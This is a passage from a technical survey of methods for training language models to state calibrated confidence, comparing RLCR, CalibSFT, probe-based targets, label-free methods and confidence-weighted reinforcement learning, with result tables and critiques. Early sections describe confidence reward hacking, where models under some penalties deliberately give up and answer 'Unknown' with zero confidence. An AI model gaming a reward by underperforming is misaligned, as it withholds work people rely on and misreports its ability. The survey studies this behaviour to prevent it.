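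Tan and colleagues then showed that hacking also occurs on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, from which they had removed two passages per question at random. Accuracy by difficulty was as follows:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
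| RLCR with double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which fits the theory. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

Results on other datasets show that the incentive to give up, though real, does not reliably predict the outcome of a particular run. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the double penalty hardly changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. On DeepMath, it reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every difficulty level, including easy problems that the model could solve more than half the time.

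The RLCR reward itself mostly preserved accuracy. On the hard questions of all four datasets, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.1 points lower than with a correctness reward. That could be noise, or it could be because RLCR gives less credit for progress on hard questions.

Rewards that pass the test can still treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. RLCR penalises them equally. Tan and colleagues also tried a reward of $p$ for a right answer and $p+\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 0.8, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward about twice as much as stating 0.7, so this reward penalises overconfidence more. Training with it cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly. Preventing hacking therefore does not ensure that training goes well.

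Another way to avoid hacking is to train only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. ReDoubt, a method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, does this with a model that has already learned to reason. A pure calibration penalty is much safer in this setup because training does not steer the model towards different answers.

### What RLCR achieves

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with several of these methods. They tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions:

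| Training | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% | 0.811 | 0.169 | 43.7% | 0.699 | 0.240 |

RLCR more than halved the calibration error on mathematics and improved discrimination, with no loss of accuracy compared with a correctness reward. On the other benchmarks, the gains were smaller and the calibration error remained large. ReDoubt did about as well, with better calibration outside mathematics. Training for correctness alone slightly improved calibration on mathematics, where accuracy rose, and worsened it elsewhere.

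*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) used the same reward on factual questions. After training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

The model did more than lower all its ratings. Stating 0.358 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.230, and the trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. (The starting ECE may be too low. The paper also reports an overconfidence gap of 0.523 for the untrained model, and ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, if that is what the gap measures.)

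### Why stated confidence can get stuck

RLCR doesn't always teach a model to use the whole confidence scale. In Wang and colleagues' RLCR run, the model's stated confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values throughout.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually states, and untrained models state very few. In three models that they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient that makes this value more or less likely is

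$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all values. A rare value therefore gets a small push, however good it is.

Suppose a model has an even chance of being right but states 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 2%. The gradient towards 0.5 is then about 0.004, compared with 0.05 if the model stated both values equally often. There is also an 85% chance that no rollout in a group of eight states 0.5, in which case GRPO cannot compare the two values.

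As a result, the trained model's stated confidence reflected difficulty poorly. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on Minerva Math than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues say that AUROC did not improve during the RLCR run, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 0.719 to 0.824 in their test results.

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), RLCR's confidence estimates were still weak after 40 steps but had improved substantially by step 80, so RLCR does not always get stuck. But the trained model mostly gave confidence values near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to express moderate doubt. The paper's own method, CoCal, estimates confidence with a separate companion trained on the model's graded rollouts. One version, trained on rollouts from only the first 10 steps, reached an ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.868.

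### Teaching the full range of values first

CalibSFT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question, check them against the answer key, and assign each response a target confidence:

$$c^* = 0.5\,q_x + 0.5\,z$$

where $q_x$ is the share of the 50 responses that are right, and $z$ is 1 if this particular response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the true success rate, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should learn to state 0.6. A model that can tell them apart perfectly would learn to state 0.8 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0, and would need later training to correct this.

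Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses are right or all are wrong, which made 61% of the targets exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. They fine-tune the model on the confidence in all these responses but on the reasoning only in the right ones, so that it learns to give lower confidence to wrong answers without being trained to produce them.

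CalibSFT alone lowered ECE to 0.142 on mathematics and 0.255 on the other benchmarks. But on the other benchmarks AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model became better calibrated on unfamiliar questions but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.713 and lowered ECE to 0.182 on those benchmarks. On mathematics, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.863 and an ECE of 0.086. All four results were better than those of either stage alone. CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination for the other four reinforcement learning methods in the study, including ReDoubt.

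### Reading confidence from hidden states

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, take the target from the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network computes for each token at a given layer. They fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, to the hidden state just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe's ECE was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for Qwen3 14B's stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that the probe was not trained on, the figures were 0.075 and 0.661.

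The Probe-SD method teaches the model to state the probe's estimate as its confidence. The model answers training questions, the probe scores each response, and a program replaces the stated confidence with that score. A second language model then checks that the wording still fits the new number. In one example, the model wrongly named York as a European City of Culture with a confidence of 85, and the program changed the confidence to 66. Fine-tuning on such responses cut Qwen3 14B's expected calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual questions.

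Probe scores also worked better as targets than each question's measured success rate, even though the success rate estimates accuracy better. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is because the probe captures what the model's hidden states contain, which the model can learn to express, while it can only memorise whatever else the success rate reflects.

The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Among answers to the same question, which are what GRPO compares, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3 14B and 0.637 for the other model in the study. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of several answers, it did about as well as a majority vote. They therefore recommend labelling every answer to a question with the average probe score for that question, which lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions further, to 0.099. This makes the stated confidence more accurate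 but deliberately gives all answers to the same question the same confidence label.

### Calibration without an answer key

All these targets depend on graded answers at some point, which training on confidence is meant to avoid. Two methods replace the graded answers with signals from the model itself.

Hedna (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, uses P(True), the probability that the model calls its own answer correct. This is often better calibrated than the number the model writes. Hedna's method, SECL, trains the stated confidence to match it while the model is in use:

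1. A monitor watches the entropy of the model's predictions and starts a round of 50 training questions when the type of question seems to change.
2. A frozen copy of the model answers each question, states its confidence and generates some plausible wrong answers.
3. The program computes P(True) for the answer and normalises it using the wrong ones, which guards against a model that approves of everything.
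4. If the result differs clearly from the stated confidence, a small weight update moves the stated confidence towards it.

SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions and cut ECE by 56% to 78% on four small models. But Hedna lists a trade-off between calibration and discrimination among its limitations, and calibration did not improve equally in every subject. The method also depends on P(True) being a better signal than the model's stated confidence before training. If a model firmly believes a wrong answer, both will be high and SECL will not correct the overconfidence.

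Agreement between responses is the other signal. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses self-consistency, the chance that a second response to the same question gives the same answer. Measuring it precisely for one question takes many responses, but the paper's method, BASC, needs only two per question because it pools many questions. For example, if a model's average token probability is about 0.9 on 200 questions, and the second response agrees with the first on 140 of them, BASC learns to convert a score of 0.9 into a confidence of 0.7. It fits this conversion over the whole range of scores, so that a higher score never gets a lower confidence. Once the conversion is fitted, BASC can estimate confidence from a single response.

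Zollo and colleagues prove that this confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, although slowly. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the bound on the error takes 64 times as many questions. Agreement isn't correctness, however, and they separate the two sources of error explicitly:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|$$

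Here $C$ is the reported confidence, $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $S$ is self-consistency. The guarantee covers only the first term on the right. The second depends on how closely self-consistency tracks correctness, which can't be measured without labelled data. Zollo and colleagues report that BASC substantially improved calibration to correctness across nine models and five tasks, so the second term was evidently small enough in those tests for the method to be useful.

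It would grow under a majority-vote reward, which pushes agreement towards 100% even where the majority answer is wrong. BASC would then report near-certainty throughout, even though its guarantee would still hold.

BASC also leaves the language model unchanged, because the conversion happens outside it. The method therefore takes little compute, but any training on the model can make the conversion out of date.

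### Before, during or after self-improvement

Huang and colleagues compared three schedules in *Beyond Accuracy*: calibrating once before several rounds of self-improvement, calibrating after every round, and calibrating once at the end. As before, self-improvement means prompting the model to revise its answers, without changing its weights. Calibration means temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a number to make its predictions more or less confident. A small auxiliary network sets that number.

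The paper is inconsistent about which schedule is best. According to its abstract, calibrating after every round reduces ECE most, but according to its results and conclusion, calibrating once at the end works best. The detailed results seem more reliable. In them, ECE is much lower with calibration at the end than with either of the other two schedules. For Llama 2, calibrating first led to a higher ECE than self-improvement without calibration.

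The effect on accuracy was different. Calibrating first steadily improved accuracy in the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For Llama 2, calibrating after every round gave the highest accuracy, though accuracy still declined over the rounds. Temperature scaling doesn't change which option has the highest probability, so any real effect on accuracy must come from changes in how the model samples its feedback and revisions.

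The best time to calibrate therefore depends on how the confidence will be used. Calibrating at the end of training suits a user who wants to know which answers to trust. It is too late for a method that uses confidence as the training signal, because that method needs well-calibrated confidence throughout training.

Calibrating only at the start is risky when the weights change too. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) took six confidence estimators developed on a base model and applied them after reinforcement learning had trained the model to act as an agent. On a set of factual questions, four of the six lost between 12% and 34% of their AUROC, and the worst fell from 0.745 to 0.491, slightly below chance. Of the other two, one hardly changed and one improved. Both rely less on the details of how the model works through a task, which the training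 had altered.

### Correct confidence and faithful confidence

Some methods instead aim to make a model's statements match its internal uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* calls this faithful calibration. Its method, RLMF, has the model judge its own performance and uses the quality of those judgements to refine the ranking of responses in preference training. RLMF first trains numerical confidence scores, then edits the responses to express the same uncertainty in words. The paper reports gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy.

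Faithful confidence can still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its responses and states a confidence of 0.9, it reports its uncertainty faithfully, but its confidence in that answer should be zero. Conversely, RLCR might teach a model to state a confidence of 0.3 on a type of question it usually gets wrong, even if it gives the same answer every time. That confidence would match its accuracy but not its internal uncertainty.

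A faithful confidence score shows users the model's internal uncertainty, which would otherwise be hidden. Using the score as a reward adds little over using that uncertainty directly, because any mismatch between the uncertainty and correctness is also present in the score.

### The labels each method needs

| Method | Source of the target | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-M and PPO-C | A reward model's view of quality | Human preferences, but no answer key |
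| RLCR and ReDoubt | Whether each answer is right | An answer key for the training questions |
| CalibSFT | Success rate over 50 responses, and whether each is right | An answer key for the training questions |
| CoCal | Whether the model's rollouts are right | An answer key for those rollouts |
| Probe-SD | A probe of the hidden states | Graded answers to 10,000 questions to fit the probe |
| Temperature scaling | Observed accuracy | Graded answers to fit the scaling |
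| SECL | The model's own P(True) | None |
| BASC | Agreement between two responses | None |
| RLMF | The model's internal uncertainty | None for the target itself |

Methods that train without labels still need some graded answers for evaluation, because ECE and AUROC can't be measured without them, but the number can be small. With 400 graded answers, the margin of error on accuracy is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the gaps of 20 points or more between confidence and accuracy that are common in models without this training.

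## Does better-aligned confidence make a better training signal?

Aligning a model's confidence before training on it makes sense only if aligned confidence gives better rewards than unaligned confidence, stays aligned as the model trains on it, and works on kinds of problems where it hasn't been checked. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) tested the first condition directly by training two versions of a model on their own verdicts, after teaching only one of them to judge itself accurately. Other recent methods still score responses against known answers and use confidence only to decide how much each response changes the weights.

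### An agent that judges its own database queries

In Zhu's text-to-SQL task, the model reads a question about a database and writes an SQL query to answer it. The database runs the query and returns the results or an error message. The model then reflects on the query and the feedback, and writes a score of 1 if it believes it has answered the question or 0 if it doesn't. In the multi-turn version, it can make up to six attempts, and its last score counts.

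This score draws on evidence from outside the model, so it is not a purely internal reward. A query that produces an error message is almost certainly wrong, and an empty result is often suspicious. Even with this evidence, 54.3% of the answers that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct judged wrong were right. After ordinary GRPO with an answer key raised the model's accuracy from 68.7% to 75.1%, 44.4% of the answers it judged wrong were still right.

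Zhu attributes the problem to GRPO giving the verdict tokens the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. Training therefore discourages the verdict when the model correctly labels its own query as wrong, and encourages the verdict when the model expresses doubt about a correct query.

### The calibration bonus

Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a small bonus whenever the verdict matches the outcome. If $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the model's own score, the reward becomes

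$$\tilde r = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s = r]$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is 0.1 for the first two thirds of training and zero after that. The bonus requires the answer key for every rollout but no extra annotation.

In a group with one rollout of each kind, the rewards and advantages are as follows:

| Answer | Model's verdict | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
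| Right | Right | 1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 | −1.09 |

An honest admission of error still gets a negative advantage here, but a smaller one. The bonus has a much stronger effect in groups where every answer is wrong, which provide no training signal in ordinary GRPO. If half the rollouts in such a group admit the error, the bonus gives them an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however small $\alpha$ is.

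The bonus also avoids the confidence reward hacking that some scoring-rule rewards encourage. A deliberately wrong answer with an honest verdict earns 0.1. A real attempt with a chance $q$ of success earns $0.1 + 0.9q$ on average even if the model rejects it, so giving up never earns more. A model that maximizes its expected reward will claim success when $q$ is above one half and reject its answer when $q$ is below.

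Zhu trained on 4,660 questions for six passes and averaged the results over five test sets:

| Model and setting | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | RefGRPO | Correct verdicts: untrained | GRPO | RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one turn | 52.1% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 65.1% | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, one turn | 56.8% | 69.4% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, multi-turn | 57.2% | 72.5% | 72.9% | 70.7% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
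| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, multi-turn | 68.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

On the 7B model, the share of rejected answers that were actually right fell from 44.4% with GRPO to 7.7% with RefGRPO. This drop is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because the published rates imply that the RefGRPO model rejected fewer than 2% of its answers, although 23.5% were wrong. It had mostly learned to accept its answers. When it claimed success, it was wrong 22.4% of the time, hardly better than the 22.8% with GRPO.

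The 3B model in the one-turn setting learned more. It rejected about a tenth of its answers and caught only about 30% of its errors, but at least 98.7% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The GRPO version caught 26.3% of its errors, and only 76.3% of the answers it rejected were wrong. For a yes-or-no verdict, these rates give AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.61.

### Training on the verdict alone

Zhu's second phase trained this 3B model in the one-turn setting for two passes over the data. It started from a GRPO checkpoint and a RefGRPO checkpoint, both taken before accuracy levelled off. The model's own score replaced the outcome reward, so a rollout received 1 if the model claimed success and 0 if it didn't. There was no calibration bonus, and the update excluded the reflection tokens, so training could not directly teach the model to write more favourable verdicts.

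| Test set | GRPO before | GRPO after | RefGRPO before | RefGRPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Dev | 78.0% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| Spider-DK | 66.5% | 70.3% | 65.4% | 69.0% |
| Spider-Realistic | 74.4% | 71.5% | 72.4% | 74.4% |
| Spider-Test | 78.5% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 79.6% |
| BIRD-Dev | 44.3% | 45.4% | 41.9% | 48.2% |
| Average | 68.3% | 68.8% | 67.1% | 69.9% |

The better-aligned model gained 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. Training on its own verdicts brought the better-aligned model almost to the 70.2% that the full labelled run with RefGRPO had reached.

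How often each model claimed success helps explain the difference. The ordinary model's rate quickly rose to nearly 1.0, even though the update skipped its reflections. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, which left few reward differences for GRPO to train on. The RefGRPO model's rate stayed at about 0.83. If each rollout claimed success independently at that rate, all eight verdicts in a group would match only 23% of the time. Real verdicts cluster by question, so the true share is probably higher, but many groups would still produce an update.

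A separate test by Zhu fits this account. Each fully trained model answered every question eight times, and Zhu measured accuracy on only the answers that the model marked as correct. Accuracy was 71.9% on these answers, compared with 70.3% on all answers, for RefGRPO, and 69.8% compared with 69.2% for GRPO. The test compares answers to the same question, which is the comparison a group-relative method needs. It also suggests how much a model can gain from its own judgments, because training that moved all the probability to the answers marked as correct would end at about these accuracies. RefGRPO gained more than GRPO in this test (1.6 points compared with 0.6), as it did in the second phase (2.8 compared with 0.5), though the test used later checkpoints.

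### How much the comparison proves

The result supports the first claim, that aligned confidence gives a better reward, but the effect is small: a final gap of 1.1 points between the two models, from one pair of runs. Zhu reports no repeated runs with different seeds, and the ordinary model's changes on individual test sets ranged from −2.9 to +3.8 points, which suggests a good deal of noise. The RefGRPO model also started 1.2 points lower, so it may have had easier gains to make. BIRD also widens the average gap, which is about 0.8 points on the other four test sets.

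The comparison also can't separate the effect of more informative verdicts from the effect of more varied ones, because the calibrated model's verdicts were both, while the other model had nearly stopped learning. Variety alone could matter, since random rewards also vary and have improved Qwen models before. Zhu doesn't report two controls that would help. The first would shuffle the calibrated model's verdicts among the rollouts for each question, which would keep the variety but remove the information. The second would reward any query that runs without an error message, since the verdict may partly be a substitute for that simpler check.

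Finally, the better verdicts came from training on labelled questions. The second phase needed no answer key, but it presumably reused the questions from the first, for which Zhu already had one. The method's practical appeal is that a model trained on a limited set of labelled questions could then judge its own answers to a much larger unlabelled set. Testing that would require new questions in the second phase.

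### How long the advantage lasts

At 128 questions per step, two passes over 4,660 questions take about 73 steps. That is long enough to reveal the fastest collapses seen with uncalibrated internal rewards, but not the slower ones, which took hundreds of steps.

The signal may also run out. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers to a question are right and the model accepts them, 20% are wrong but it accepts them, and 10% are wrong and it rejects them. Rewarding acceptance removes the rejected answers. If the other two groups keep their relative proportions, accuracy rises to 70/90, or 78%, but accepted errors also grow from 20% to 22% of answers. Every rollout then earns the same reward. To improve further, the model would have to start recognising errors that it used to accept, which the reward does not encourage.

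RefGRPO's schedule gives weak evidence that good judgement persists after the bonus is removed. The bonus is off for the last third of the first phase, about 73 steps. In the multi-turn setting, the 3B model's verdicts were correct 76.3% of the time with this schedule and 76.5% with the bonus on throughout. But the answer key still set the reward during the steps without the bonus, so the model gained nothing by claiming success. The second claim, that aligned confidence stays aligned once it is the reward, has been tested only in Zhu's short run.

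### Weighting the answer key instead of replacing it

If a model's confidence replaces the answer key as the source of reward, a confident error gets a high reward and becomes more likely. If confidence only weights the training signal from the answer key, the error still gets a negative advantage, and confidence determines how negative. Inaccurate confidence then makes learning less efficient but does not reverse its direction.

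A confidence reward reinforces responses in which the model already has high confidence, whereas weighting methods usually give the most weight to correct responses with low confidence and incorrect responses with high confidence.

CREDO, the method of Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trains the confidence and uses it as a weight in the same run. After its answer, the model writes a short analysis of what could be wrong and then reaches a slot reserved for one of two special tokens, H for high confidence and L for low. Its confidence is the relative probability of H:

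$$c = \frac{\pi_\theta(H)}{\pi_\theta(H)+\pi_\theta(L)}$$

The training loss includes the squared difference between $c$ and a target, the average of the rollout's result (1 or 0) and its group's success rate. Because the gradient can move $c$ directly, $c$ is less likely than stated confidence to get stuck on a few values. On mathematics, CREDO produced 372 distinct confidence levels, compared with 15 to 22 for the trained models that write their confidence as a number.

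CREDO then multiplies the advantage of rollout $i$ by

$$w_i = 1 + \kappa\,\bigl(|a_i - c_i| - \text{group mean of } |a - c|\bigr)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\kappa$ is 0.25 for mathematics and 0.5 for code. Suppose a group has two right answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, and two wrong ones with 0.8 and 0.2. The gaps are 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.45. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, the weights are 0.83, 1.13, 1.18 and 0.88. The confident error therefore gets about a third more push than the hesitant one.

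Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with three random seeds and compared CREDO with RLCR and with DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately:

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, code | ECE, code | AUROC, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 0.472 | 0.644 | 45.5% | 0.418 | 0.690 |
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
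| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO had the best average on every measure. In single-seed runs, removing the weighting lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on code. These drops are surprisingly large, because the weights can change an update by at most a quarter on mathematics and a half on code.

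### Accuracy and alignment do not move together

Fan and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to better confidence. Their own runs with different strengths of the calibration loss cast some doubt on this. The weighting stayed on in all of them:

| Strength of calibration loss | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, code | ECE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 0.241 | 61.1% | 0.172 |
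| 0.01 | 71.5% | 0.123 | 58.1% | 0.044 |
| 0.03 (default) | 75.3% | 0.094 | 61.4% | 0.052 |
| 0.05 | 70.8% | 0.103 | 58.3% | 0.042 |
| 0.10 | 71.6% | 0.089 | 57.7% | 0.042 |

On code, the model with no calibration loss was almost as accurate as the best one, although its ECE was more than three times as high. On mathematics, three settings with ECEs between 0.089 and 0.103 had accuracies that differed by up to 4.5 points. The default setting did well on mathematics with all three seeds, so its result is probably not luck. But if better alignment were the reason for its accuracy, the other well-aligned runs should have been more accurate too.

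Fan and colleagues also applied the same weighting to the confidence that RLCR and DCPO models write down. RLCR improved by 1.9 points on mathematics and 0.6 on code, and DCPO by 0.1 and 0.2. Fan and colleagues argue that written confidence has too few distinct values to tell rollouts apart. However, when they computed a finer score from the probabilities of the digits, DCPO's accuracy was 2.5 points lower on mathematics and 1.9 lower on code than with no weighting. A lack of distinct values therefore can't be the only reason the gains were small.

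### SCARL and the gap between outcome and confidence

Ke, Zhou and Wu (2026), in *SCARL*, use a confidence that needs no training, the log-probability of the whole response. They divide it by its standard deviation within the group and by a temperature of 5, then apply a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. With $t_i$ as 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the gap is

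$$|t_i - p_i|$$

Each response's weight is its gap divided by the average gap among responses with the same outcome.

In the example below, two responses have a log-probability of −20 and two have −60, so the standard deviation is 20:

| Response | Log-probability | $p$ | Gap | Weight | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | −20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | +1 | +0.93 |
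| Right, hesitant | −60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.07 | +1 | +1.07 |
| Wrong, confident | −20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −1 | −1.20 |
| Wrong, hesitant | −60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1 | −0.80 |

With the groups of eight that Ke and colleagues used, the effect falls almost entirely on errors. A response whose share is 20% above the average of one eighth gets a weight of 1.20 if it is wrong and 0.97 if it is right. SCARL therefore mainly strengthens the correction of confident errors.

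Dividing by the average for each outcome is essential. In a group of eight responses with equal confidence, the raw gaps would be 0.875 for right responses and 0.125 for wrong ones, so the wrong ones would hardly count. When Ke and colleagues left this step out, Qwen3 1.7B Base averaged 47.0% on pass@32 after training, compared with 46.6% before.

The shares add up to 1 even if every response is right, so they don't estimate the chance of being right. Ke and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses to the same question, in units of their spread (Cohen's $d$), rather than calibration. When they added SCARL to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for Qwen3 4B Base, this gap rose from 0.65 to 1.06 by the end of training. If the log-probabilities of both kinds of response were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC within a question would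 have risen from about 0.68 to 0.77. Some of that may reflect length, because longer responses have lower probabilities.

Pass@32 for the same model averaged 54.5% before training, 67.1% with DAPO and 69.5% with SCARL added. SCARL improved 14 of the 16 combinations of four training algorithms and four models, and the average gain over all 16 was 1.0 point. These gains are encouraging because training on confidence alone may narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

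Single comparisons in the paper are less reliable, since each score comes from a single run, at the checkpoint that did best on the test sets. The temperature experiments show how much noise there may be. Raising the temperature makes the shares more equal and brings SCARL closer to the plain algorithm, which scored 56.4%. SCARL scored 57.1% at a temperature of 5, so at 10 it should score between the two, but it scored 54.7%. An ablation that ignored the outcome when computing the gaps scored 56.6%, only 0.5 points below the full method, which is too little to prove that the gain comes from alignment. The 14 improvements out of 16 are better evidence that the weighting helps, but they don't show why.

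### Preference pairs for single steps

CASPO, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, applies confidence to each step of the reasoning. The aim is to avoid reinforcing bad steps that happen to end in a right answer. CASPO measures confidence in a step as its negative average token entropy, while a separate model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct, decides whether the step is correct. The two results determine what happens:

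| Step | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | No pair | No pair |
| Right but uncertain | The step itself | A competing step that the model finds likely |
| Wrong | A correct step | The step itself |

DPO then trains the model on the pairs. After each round, the trained model becomes the reference for the next. Every wrong step forms a pair regardless of the model's confidence in it, so confidence only selects among the right steps. The competing step in the second case could also be a valid way to continue, and training would then make sound reasoning less likely.

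CASPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.4% to 50.6% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, compared with 46.6% for GRPO. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it raised accuracy from 24.1% to 29.1%, compared with 25.5% for GRPO. Its leads over DPO-VP, another method based on preference pairs, were smaller, at 1.5 and 0.3 points respectively. A specialised mathematics model judges every step in CASPO, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge, and the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

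### Does aligned confidence carry over to other problems?

Chen and colleagues report gains on five tasks outside their mathematics benchmarks, including logic puzzles and questions about tables, but these figures look too regular. They tested three models on each task, and the five training methods rank in the same order in all 15 cases. CASPO's inference method, which searches through reasoning steps and drops the uncertain ones, raises each of the 15 scores by 5% of its value, to within 0.1 points. Separate measurements on unrelated tasks would rarely agree so closely, so these results need independent confirmation before they can support claims about transfer.

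Zhu's largest gain in the second phase, 6.3 points, was on BIRD, which Zhu does not list among the sources of the training questions. This suggests that a model's verdicts can remain useful on unfamiliar databases. All five test sets are text-to-SQL, so the results don't show whether the verdicts would be useful on a different task.

Fan and colleagues went further by training models on mathematics and testing them on code, and the reverse:

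| Training | Accuracy, maths to code | ECE, maths to code | Accuracy, code to maths | ECE, code to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 49.5% | 0.315 | 56.4% | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 50.2% | 0.228 | 51.5% | 0.170 |
| DCPO | 50.8% | 0.330 | 54.8% | 0.205 |
| CREDO | 50.4% | 0.138 | 56.0% | 0.117 |

CREDO's calibration transferred well between mathematics and code. A model trained on code had an ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.855 on mathematics, and the ECE was close to the 0.103 of a model trained on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.138 on code, about twice the 0.064 of a model trained on code but still far lower than with the other methods. CREDO's accuracy advantage disappeared in both directions.

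Calibration is the more useful of the two to carry over for anyone who wants to train without an answer key, because the confidence has to work on questions that have no labels. But these ECEs and AUROCs pool many questions, so they may mostly show that the model can tell hard questions from easy ones. Mathematics and code are also fairly similar, since both require step-by-step reasoning towards an answer that a program can check. Fan and colleagues did not test the third claim directly, which would mean taking the model trained on code and using its confidence as the only reward on mathematics.

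## What can be done where no correct answers are available?

A model whose confidence matches its accuracy in mathematics may still be confidently wrong in a field where nobody can check its answers. In such a field, developers can build a reward only from the model's own behaviour, which limits what any such reward can achieve.

### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions. It says yes to each 80% of the time, with the same token probabilities and the same spread of responses. Yes is right for the first question and wrong for the second. An internal reward is some function $F$ of a response and the model's output distribution:

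$$r(x,y) = F\bigl(y,\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\bigr)$$

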